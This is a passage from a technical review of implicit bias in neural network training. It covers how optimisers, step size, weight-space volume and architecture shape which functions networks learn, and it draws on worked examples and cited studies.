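Training β directly but multiplying each gradient by 4β gives the same path, so an observer who sees only β cannot tell whether the factor comes from the architecture or the optimiser.

Natural gradient descent replaces the gradient ∇L with H⁻¹∇L, where H is a chosen metric. If the metric measures changes in the function itself, then H = JᵀJ = 4w². This gives ẇ = −2wg/(4w²) = −g/(2w), and so β̇ = −g, without the factor 4β. The maps β = w³ and β = e^w also give β̇ = −g. The table uses g = −1.

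| Optimiser for w | Rate of change of β | At β = 1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −4βg | 4 | 0.04 |
| Sign descent | −2√β·sign(g) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Natural gradient | −g | 1 | 1 |

J enters gradient descent twice, first when the chain rule turns the slope in β into a slope in w, and again when the step in w changes β. Sign descent removes one of these factors because it ignores the size of the slope, and natural gradient removes both.

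With a single coefficient, the choice of optimiser changes only the speed of training, but with two it also changes the solution. Suppose β₁ = w₁² and β₂ = w₂², both weights start at 0.01, and the network is trained on the single example x = (1, 2) with target 2. Gradient flow leads to (β₁, β₂) = (0.010, 0.995), almost the minimum ℓ1 solution. Natural gradient flow leads to (0.4, 0.8), as in a plain linear model. Changing the optimiser therefore removes the architecture's preference for sparse functions, even though the network and the data are the same.

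The cancellation requires infinitely small steps. At β = 0.01 with g = −1, a natural gradient step of size 0.1 on w moves β to 0.36, while a gradient step of the same size directly on β gives 0.11. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues show that natural gradient descent with finite steps can reach different solutions for different step sizes. The cancellation also requires a network that can change its function in every direction. No optimiser can make w² negative, and at w = 0 the metric has no inverse. Practitioners train networks with approximations to natural gradient, if they use it at all, so the architecture keeps some influence.

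The claim that the architecture governs the bias therefore holds only for optimisers that respond to the parametrisation. Gradient descent responds strongly to it, which helps explain why theorists who study gradient descent find such large effects of architecture.

### Step size, noise and stability

If gradient descent starts from zero and converges on a plain linear model with squared loss, it reaches the same solution whatever the step size, even when each step uses only a few examples. This is because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input.

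In other architectures, the step size limits which solutions gradient descent can settle at. Near an exact fit, a small displacement δ of the weights becomes (I − ηH)δ after one step, where H is now the Hessian of the loss. If H has an eigenvalue above 2/η, the displacement grows and the weights move away from the fit. For b = uv with target 4 and loss ½(uv − 4)², the largest eigenvalue at an exact fit is u² + v², which is 8 for (2, 2) and 17 for (4, 1). With a step size of 0.2 the limit is 10, so gradient descent can remain at (2, 2) but not at (4, 1).

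The smallest value of u² + v² for a given b is 2|b|, so weights that compute b can be stable only if |b| ≤ 1/η. With b = w instead, the eigenvalue is 1 for every b, so the step size excludes either all fits or none. Whether a large step size favours some functions over others therefore depends on the architecture.

For ReLU networks, stability translates into smoothness. Take one input and one hidden layer, f(x) = Σₖaₖ·max(0, wₖx + bₖ) + c, with the squared loss (1/2n)Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². At an exact fit, the largest eigenvalue of H is at least the squared length of the average gradient ∇f over the training inputs. Let pₖ be the fraction of inputs on which unit k is active, and let mₖ be the average distance of inputs from its kink, counting inactive ones as zero. The average gradient has the entry 1 for c, aₖpₖ for bₖ, and |wₖ|mₖ for aₖ. Leaving out the entries for wₖ and using the inequality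 of means gives

2/η ≥ 1 + Σₖ(aₖ²pₖ² + wₖ²mₖ²) ≥ 1 + 2Σₖ|aₖwₖ|pₖmₖ,

and therefore

Σₖ|aₖwₖ|·pₖmₖ ≤ 1/η − ½.

The product |aₖwₖ| is the change in slope at the kink, so a larger step size allows only straighter functions. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved a bound of this kind for networks with one input, and Nacson and colleagues studied networks with several inputs.

The bound is much stricter in the middle of the data than at the edges. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the step size is 0.5, a single kink at 0 can change the slope by at most 12. At 0.8 the limit is 1,500, because a unit with its kink there can be inactive on nine tenths of the inputs. The minimum weight norm penalises kinks equally at both places if it doesn't count the biases. The bound identifies which fits gradient descent must leave, but not which stable fit it will reach.

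Gradient noise doesn't relax this bound, since the average displacement under random sampling follows the same equation. Noise can have a larger effect in Adam, where v averages the squares of individual gradients. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.5 for some weight, the average is 0.25 and full-batch Adam moves the weight by about 1 in units of the learning rate. With one example per step and long averages, it moves the weight by only 0.25/√0.625, or about 0.32. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data on which Adam with one example per step reaches the ℓ2 margin instead of the ℓ∞ margin. Sign descent with momentum reaches the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size. For mini-batch steepest descent, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) shows that variance reduction, which corrects for sampling noise, restores the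 full-batch bias at any batch size, though it may do so more slowly.

### Can an optimiser change what kind of solution a network learns?

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and should also design them to produce solutions with particular properties. On this view, the architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the optimiser narrows these to the ones that training can reach.

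Their main experiments concern forgetting. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They compared stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, which accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. They tuned each optimiser separately and started all three from the same weights. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks. In a network with 100 hidden units, Shampoo also produced activations that varied along fewer directions.

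In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the final pair, even at lower learning rates. With Shampoo, it retained some accuracy on the earlier pairs, and its internal representations of different digits overlapped less. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo avoids unnecessary movement of the weights, so that each task uses less of the network's capacity. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others, and the researchers present the experiments more as thought experiments than as a new method.

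Pascanu and colleagues also discuss Power-propagation, an existing method that replaces each weight θ by φ|φ|^(α−1) with α > 1. Small weights then change slowly and many stay near zero, so one can delete them after training with little loss of accuracy. They point out that one could instead keep the original weights and multiply each gradient by a power of |θ|. In the limit of small steps the power is 2 − 2/α, which for α = 2 gives the factor 4|θ| from the case β = w². Power-propagation also works much less well with ordinary Adam, as one would expect, since Adam partly removes the effect of parametrisation.

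They acknowledge the objection that a designer could put the same preference into the architecture. They answer, in part, that someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose the optimiser. Their experiments support the claim that the choice of optimiser matters, but they tested only small, fully connected networks on digit images. They did not measure whether replacing Adam with Shampoo changes the learned function more or less than replacing a fully connected network with a convolutional one.

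## Do randomly drawn weights that fit the data show the same bias?

One can also train a network without an optimiser, by redrawing all its weights at random until it fits the training data. Researchers call this guess-and-check. It uses no gradients, so any preference it shows among interpolating functions comes from F and the distribution of the weights.

The preference arises because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. The volume of a function f is the probability P(f) that weights drawn from a stated distribution compute it. If f fits the training set S, guess-and-check returns it with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total volume of the functions that fit S. If f does not fit, the probability is zero. The training data therefore eliminate some functions without changing the relative volumes of the rest.

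### Volume, metric and representation cost

The three quantities summarise F in different ways. The representation cost of a function depends only on the shortest weight vector that computes it. The metric depends only on weights near the current ones, while the volume depends on every weight vector that computes the function.

Volume and metric both depend on the Jacobian. In the one-weight network β = w², a small change in w hardly affects β when w is near zero, so many different weights give almost the same small β. If w is uniformly distributed, β is ten times as likely to fall within a given small distance of 0.01 as within the same distance of 1. Gradient descent, as before, changes β at a rate proportional to its size, so the small coefficients that are common among random weights are also slow to change in training.

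The three can still lead to different solutions. In the earlier two-weight network with β₁ = w₁² and β₂ = w₂², the weights that fit the example x = (1, 2) with target 2 form an ellipse, w₁² + 2w₂² = 2. If we draw weights from a wide uniform distribution and keep those that fit to within a small tolerance, they spread over this ellipse, with w₁ = √2·cos θ, w₂ = sin θ and θ uniform. If we instead draw the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, short weight vectors become more probable.

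| How one selects the weights | β, or its average |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow from weights of 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) |
| Natural gradient flow from weights of 0.01 | (0.40, 0.80) |
| Random, wide uniform distribution | (1.00, 0.50) |
| Random, Gaussian with s = 0.3 | (0.21, 0.90) |
| Random, Gaussian with s = 0.1 | (0.02, 0.99) |
| Smallest weight norm | (0, 1) |

Under the wide distribution, many draws lie close to (0, 1) or (2, 0) because volume favours small coefficients, but it does not favour either sparse solution over the other. As the Gaussian narrows, almost all of a function's probability comes from the shortest weight vectors that compute it, so ranking functions by volume becomes ranking them by representation cost.

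In classification, the maximum-margin separator can label an input differently from most of the volume of weights that fit the data, even in a linear model. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 10) both have label +1. The maximum-margin separator is (1, 0.1), which gives the new input (−1, 2) an output of −0.8. But every weight vector with two positive coefficients fits the examples, and if all directions are equally likely, 70% of these vectors give the new input a positive output.

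### Random networks usually compute simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposed volume as the main reason networks generalise. Its argument starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs f.

Someone who knows F and the distribution of the weights can work out the probability of every function and assign short code words to the probable ones. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. A program that contains F, the distribution and this code word can output f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and therefore

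P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant).

The constant is roughly the length of a program that describes the architecture and the distribution. No algorithm can compute K, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of the bound by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b). Here K̃ estimates K from how well a standard compression method shortens f, and a and b depend on the map.

The bound rules out a large volume for complex functions, but simple functions may still have a small volume. It also doesn't show that F is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. It would hold even if every function had the same tiny probability.

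They therefore measured the bias in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. In up to 10¹⁰ random draws of the weights, a few functions appeared repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were highly compressible. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. If this pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the draws could confirm only the first ten.

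The volume of all functions that fit a training set also limits the error on new data. For m examples with two labels, let ε be the average error of the networks that guess-and-check returns. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) for 10,000 images with two classes. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the trained network's error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5% and the error 32.0% for a convolutional network, and 51.8% and 34.1% for a fully connected one. The bounds are loose but rank the data sets correctly. The two CIFAR-10 bounds imply that random convolutional weights are nearly 300 orders of magnitude more likely to fit the labels than random fully connected ones. The errors differ by only about two percentage points, though, so such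 a ratio doesn't show how much the architecture matters in practice.

Applying the bound to trained networks also requires gradient descent to choose among the weights that fit the data, roughly in proportion to their volume, which Valle Pérez and colleagues state as an assumption.

### How strong does the bias have to be?

A moderate preference for simplicity isn't enough, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network's function is equally likely to have any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), a function with 100 extra bits of complexity is 2⁹⁰ times less likely, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many such functions. A random network is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to compute one of them than one of the simpler functions.

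In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias. They used the same 128 inputs and a ten-layer network with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1. When the random weights had a standard deviation of σ = 1 (apart from the usual scaling by layer width), the factors nearly cancelled. With σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but random networks nearly always computed complex functions.

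They then trained both versions on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, the network with σ = 8 made many more errors and usually learned a function more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse with larger σ.

This experiment varied the distribution of the weights and kept the wiring fixed, so it shows that volume depends on that distribution as well as on F. How much the distribution matters varies with the activation function. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by a positive number doesn't change any predicted label. Doubling the input of a tanh unit makes its curve steeper, and stacking several steep layers produces a function with many bends. Changing σ also changes where training starts,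 so the larger error could come partly from the path training takes rather than from the volumes.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared more components. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid, and measured the output's complexity by how quickly it varied and how well it compressed. ReLU networks almost always computed smooth functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections lowered complexity, multiplying hidden values together raised it, and width made no difference.

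Not all neural networks are therefore biased toward simple functions. Teney and colleagues built an extreme case, a network whose adjustable weights are the sizes and phases of sine waves of every frequency. With random weights, its output looks like noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it isn't biased toward any level of complexity.

A weaker bias toward simplicity is better for some tasks. In one, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M. Smaller values of M make the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4 but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions when Teney and colleagues multiplied each activation's input by a suitable constant,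 and the best constant was larger for smaller M. Others failed with every constant, so matching the network's bias to the complexity of the task helps but isn't sufficient.

They also tested whether the starting point matters by starting gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not lead to a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture influences both the random network and the trained one, but it doesn't show how much of that influence comes from volume.

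Transformers show similar patterns. With random weights, GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive text. Replacing its activation functions with ReLUs made the text more repetitive, while using sine or tanh made it less repetitive.

### Does gradient descent choose by volume?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities directly. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST digits until it classified all of them correctly as odd or even. They then recorded its labels on 100 test images and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of labels as a different function. They repeated the training a million times and compared each function's frequency with its share of the volume.

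The two methods agreed closely. Average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for random weights. The functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random sample, and for most of these functions the two methods' probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement was weaker but still held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that F is the main source of the bias and that the optimiser makes second-order adjustments.

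Two limitations weaken this conclusion. Nobody can guess weights that fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues replaced the random networks with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes random networks of infinite width. Their results therefore compare a wide trained network with an infinitely wide random one, and wide networks may train close to the kernel regime, where they learn few new features. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. The probability of a full list of labels is then roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image, so the agreement over many functions largely reduces to agreement about which images are hard.

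By 2025, Mingard and colleagues had limited the explanation to why large networks generalise at all. They expect the optimiser to add further biases, especially through feature learning, and suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from these further biases.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI estimated the volume of weight space around particular trained networks. They start from the trained weights and measure how far they can move in random directions before the predictions change by more than a set amount. The volume is proportional to the average of these distances, each raised to the power of the number of weights. A few unusually flat directions, in which the predictions change slowly, dominate this average, so a small sample usually gives far too low an estimate. They reduce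 the error by using gradient information from the optimiser to sample flat directions more often.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that the probability of random initial weights landing in this neighbourhood is about one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers often use to store one. Because the method tends to underestimate volume, the true probability may be much larger. Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute number. Networks that overfitted and generalised badly had smaller volumes, and the volume shrank as language models trained.

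Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples weights exactly in proportion to volume, because optimisers don't do so within a single low-loss region. They find it more plausible that the total probability of ending in a region matches its volume. On this view, they suggest, natural gradient descent removes the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume, because it cancels the effect of the parametrisation. Adam removes part of that advantage, which may explain why it and similar optimisers often generalise worse than stochastic gradient descent. The two-weight example gives limited support to this explanation, since natural gradient flow reached the less sparse solution.

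A solution that occupies a large volume does not necessarily generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution's volume depends on the training set that defines the loss. The solutions that networks find with little data have the largest volumes under the loss for that small set. Solutions that generalise better can have smaller volumes under the same loss, and the larger, worse regions disappear only with more data.

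### Drawing weights until they fit

Guess-and-check avoids the Gaussian-process approximation but is extremely slow. If a random network were equally likely to produce any labelling, fitting 32 examples with binary labels would take about four billion draws on average.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran the test at this small scale, training a convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights on 2 to 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Guess-and-check and other methods without gradients generalised about as well as stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the relative volumes of good and bad solutions explain generalisation, without any need for the special properties of gradient descent. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with a different loss, but not with their sine-wave network, and therefore attribute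 the result to how the weights parametrise functions.

Peleg and Hein replied in 2024 that the apparent equality came from the choice of initialisation and from how Chiang and colleagues had normalised the loss. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises Peleg and Hein's findings. With up to 32 examples, randomly drawn networks that fit the data had a higher test error than trained ones. Extra width improved the results of gradient descent but not of guess-and-check, and extra depth made guess-and-check worse overall. If this holds generally, the benefit of extra width comes from how gradient descent searches, not from how much of weight space each function occupies.

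Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite answer with a different method and much larger training sets. They used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised at least as well as carefully trained ones. In one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

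Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict and tested sizes in between. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. To count settings too rare to find by guessing, they used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, and they steered it away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the strength of the steering at each combination shows how many settings belong to it. Some runs took more than three weeks.

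The results below are for the basic convolutional network, which has about 76,000 weights. The accuracy for random weights is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image. Training used a version of gradient descent for binary weights, with every training example in each step.

| Data | Training images | Random weights | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
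|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap between random weights and gradient descent narrows as the training set grows, here and in most of the other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate. Guessing among the ten MNIST classes gives 10% accuracy. With 30 training images, random weights achieve 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, and with 600 images they achieve 83%.

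On MNIST, however, the last column shows that random weights make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. So the absolute gap narrows partly because both methods have less room to improve. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the relative difference shrinks too. Neither measure shows that the two methods would be equal with tens of thousands of images, and the networks tested have binary weights, unlike ordinary ones.

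### What theorems say about guess-and-check

A short argument shows when guess-and-check must generalise. Suppose random weights compute the target function with probability p. A function with an error of more than ε fits m independent examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Among all the weights that fit, the expected share that computes such a bad function is therefore at most

e^(−εm)/p,

since the target alone contributes p to the volume that fits. If p is 2^(−100) and ε is 5%, then 1,500 examples bring this share below 1%, although guessing the weights would take an astronomical time. The number of examples needed grows only with log(1/p), however many weights the network has.

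Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied the case where a narrow network could compute the target but the randomly drawn network is much wider. The extra width need not reduce p much. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and there is one output, an extra unit is switched off whenever its single outgoing weight is zero. Each extra unit therefore divides p by at most three, no matter how many incoming weights it has. In this case F alone is enough for good generalisation, and gradient descent only makes the search feasible.

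In matrix factorisation, however, Alexander and colleagues (2025) proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as width increases. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent.

A 2 × 2 example shows why randomly drawn fits can lose the bias towards low rank as width grows. Suppose the true matrix has entries W₁₁ = 1, W₁₂ = 2, W₂₁ = 3 and W₂₂ = 6, which give it rank one, and W₁₁ is hidden. A network UVᵀ with one hidden unit can represent only matrices of rank at most one, so every exact fit gives W₁₁ = 2·3/6 = 1. In a very wide network with independent random weights of suitable scale, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries become independent Gaussian variables, so the known entries give no information about W₁₁. Gradient descent from small enough initial weights still tends towards low rank at large width,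 so in this model the preference for low rank comes from the path that gradient descent takes.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check improves as the factorisation gets deeper. Multiplying many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, so the product comes close to rank one. Guess-and-check and gradient descent therefore tend to find the same kind of solution in deep factorisations. But Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess-and-check worse in ReLU networks, and Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects, so the matrix result does not carry over directly to networks with activation functions.

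### Degenerate solutions and singular learning theory

Volume near an exact fit depends on how quickly the loss rises in every direction. The usual measure of flatness is the Hessian, but it fails when the loss is completely flat to second order. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, handles such cases. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most c. For small c,

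V(c) ∼ c^λ,

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the Hessian has full rank, λ is half the number of weights. In more degenerate solutions, where many changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged, it is smaller.

The network β = w² is the simplest example. With target 0 and squared loss, the loss is w⁴, so V(c) = 2c^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. With target 1, the loss is (w² − 1)², so V(c) is about 2√c and λ = 1/2. The volume for target 0 is therefore about 100 times the volume for target 1 at c = 10⁻⁸, and about 1,000 times at c = 10⁻¹². In the plain model β = w, both targets have λ = 1/2 and equal volumes.

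The coefficient matters for learning because a Bayesian learner with n examples gives weights with excess loss c a relative probability of about e^(−nc). Adding this up over the region gives a total proportional to n^(−λ). If two regions fit equally well, the ratio of their probabilities changes as a power of n, in favour of the more degenerate one. If one region fits worse, its relative probability falls exponentially in n, so a complex solution with a better fit eventually becomes more probable than a simple one. The theory thus predicts that learners may move from simple, slightly inaccurate solutions to more complex ones as data accumulate.

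*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to these ideas on the forum LessWrong, argues that large networks are not truly overparametrised and that broad basins do not fully explain generalisation. The argument makes sense if 2λ measures the effective number of weights, which can be far below the actual number. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure V(c) itself at a realistic tolerance, because the exponent λ describes only how volume shrinks as c approaches zero. A region with a smaller λ than another can still occupy less volume at the tolerance that training reaches.

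Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the 2020 comparison, objects that singular learning theory describes which functions a given map F favours but leaves unanswered the central question of why those functions generalise on real problems. For example, a model might compute w₁²·p(x) + w₂·q(x), where p and q are two patterns in the input. This map gives extra volume to functions that don't use p. Squaring w₂ instead would give extra volume to functions that don't use q. The theory applies equally well to both maps, but the first helps generalisation and the second hurts it if q is the real regularity and p is an accident of the training set.

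The same objection applies to volume. Pakman and colleagues note that a set of weights generalises well only relative to data outside the training set, and that explaining generalisation by volume is therefore circular or poorly defined. They regard the preference for simple functions as more basic because one can define it without the test data.

The complexity bound partly answers Skalse. An architecture with a short description can't give much volume to complex functions, so a map that favoured one particular complex function would need a long description. But the bound doesn't guarantee that simple functions have a large volume. The sine-wave network of Teney and colleagues also has a short description, but random weights give it functions that look like noise.

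Teney and colleagues add that researchers have kept the architectures that worked. ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation may be popular partly because they favour simple functions, and not only because of the numerical stability that people usually credit. This would explain why common architectures suit common data, even without a theorem that F must favour good functions. The explanation also requires the data to have simple structure, which Mingard and colleagues infer from the success of neural networks across many scientific problems.

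## How large is the effect of architecture in networks trained on real data?

Testing the theory on real data requires pairs of architectures in which one can compute every function the other can. If the more expressive network learns a worse function from the same examples, a lack of expressivity can't be the reason. Convolutional and fully connected networks make a good pair, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one.

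### Kernel size in linear networks

The kernel-size experiments of Jagadeesan and colleagues stay closest to the theory. Their two-layer linear networks can compute the same functions of a grey-scale image whatever the kernel size. On the digits 0 and 1, networks with 1 × 1 kernels learned coefficients with a broad mix of frequencies. The mix was somewhat sparser with 3 × 3 kernels, and only a few frequencies remained with kernels as large as the image, which is the trend the representation cost predicts.

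In another test they put each digit in the top left corner of a blank image four times as wide and high. With the smallest kernels, the learned coefficients were nonzero only around that corner. The nonzero coefficients spread as the kernel grew, and with large kernels they formed a repeating pattern across the image. A network with large kernels would therefore respond to a digit in the bottom right corner, where every training image was blank, but a network with 1 × 1 kernels would not.

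The experiments agree with the theory only qualitatively. On CIFAR-10 images with full-size kernels, gradient descent had reached a squared weight norm of 114.85, above the minimum of 82.85, when the loss fell to 10⁻⁶. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the difference to slow convergence. In a ReLU network with 1 × 1 kernels, four of five runs ended at a squared norm of 11.4 and the fifth at 109.5, probably because that run had approached a stationary point far from the minimum. The experiments compare the learned functions but do not compare their accuracy on new images.

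### Why a fully connected network needs more examples

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that a fully connected network can need far more examples than a convolutional one to learn a function that both can compute. The proof relies on a symmetry of training.

If we rotate every training and test input by the same orthogonal matrix U, which preserves lengths and angles, a network with first-layer weights W₁Uᵀ gives the same output on the rotated input Ux as a network with weights W₁ gives on x. Gradient descent keeps the two networks matched. The gradient for the first layer is a sum of terms δᵢxᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the error signal at the hidden units for example i. For the rotated inputs, each term becomes δᵢxᵢᵀUᵀ, so the two first layers differ only by the factor Uᵀ after every step. If the initial weights are independent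 Gaussian numbers, W₁ and W₁Uᵀ are equally likely starting points, so rotating the data doesn't change the distribution of the predictions.

The argument works for any depth and width, and with momentum, an ℓ2 penalty or a changing learning rate. It fails for convolutional networks, because W₁Uᵀ is generally not a convolution.

A fully connected network trained in this way can't use the fact that each entry of its input is a single pixel. Suppose each input has 1,000 entries, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. With 400 training examples, at least 60% of new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position that no training example used. Such an input is at right angles to every training input, and so is its negative, which has the opposite label. By symmetry the network treats the two alike, so it is wrong half the time on these inputs, and its overall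 error is at least 30%. A network that shares a single weight across all positions can learn the task from one example.

In their main theorem, the inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Any method with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples proportional to d² to get its error below a fixed level, because it has to be able to learn every rotated version of the task. About C^(d²/2) of these versions differ noticeably from one another, for some constant C, and each label provides at most one bit towards identifying the right one. A two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

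In a version for regression, the target is a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs, with unknown weights. A method with the symmetry needs at least d(d + 3)/4 − 1 examples to guarantee an expected squared error of at most half the average squared target. If d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 2.4 million examples, while a suitable convolutional architecture needs at most 3,072.

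In these results, the fully connected network fails even though it can compute the target, so its difficulty comes from F and the training method. The convolutional network succeeds because, as in the classical account, it has very few weights and can compute few functions. Because these explanations differ, the theorem doesn't isolate the effect of representation cost.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam treats each weight separately, so rotating the inputs can change what it learns, although reordering the pixels can't. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the task of telling two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a black one between them. A fully connected network needs at least one example for every ten pixels to reach 25% expected error, or about 307 examples for 3,072 pixels. A convolutional architecture can learn the task exactly from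 nine examples with 99% probability.

Experiments with stochastic gradient descent trained networks to classify images by whether the first or second colour channel had the larger norm. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 images. Although the CIFAR-10 images are real, their labels in this test were artificial, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much architecture matters in ordinary image recognition.

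### Starting a fully connected network from a convolutional one

In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tested whether fully connected networks have good solutions that training fails to find. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels and saved copies during training. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed the same function, with most of its weights at zero and the rest repeated many times, then continued training with every weight free to change. They used no momentum, weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

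The convolutional network reached a test accuracy of about 72%. The fully connected network reached between 55% and 57.5% when it started from ordinary random weights, and about 62.5% when it started from the weights of an untrained convolutional network. Both fully connected runs used the same architecture and training procedure, so the starting weights alone closed between a third and just under half of the gap to the convolutional network. Freeing the convolutional network's weights after about 20 passes through the data produced a network that did better than the convolutional network it came from.

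These networks also stayed close to the convolutional ones. The weights that a convolution would have fixed at zero never made up more than 8% of the total weight norm, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights were useless for prediction on their own but helped when combined with the rest, apparently by matching rough silhouettes of whole objects. d'Ascoli and colleagues found similar results with Adam and with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes.

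Fully connected networks therefore have solutions at least as good as the convolutional ones, but gradient descent doesn't find them from ordinary random weights. This supports the view that architecture works by steering gradient descent. It fits less well with Gerbelot and colleagues' view that initialisation ranks low in importance, since different initial weights in the same architecture raised accuracy by at least five percentage points.

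Learned starting weights can have an even larger effect. In meta-learning, an outer training process adjusts the initial weights so that a network learns new tasks of a certain kind well. Researchers meta-trained 430 fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer models on three tasks. The performance differences between architectures became much smaller and in some cases disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against treating architecture as the dominant source of bias.

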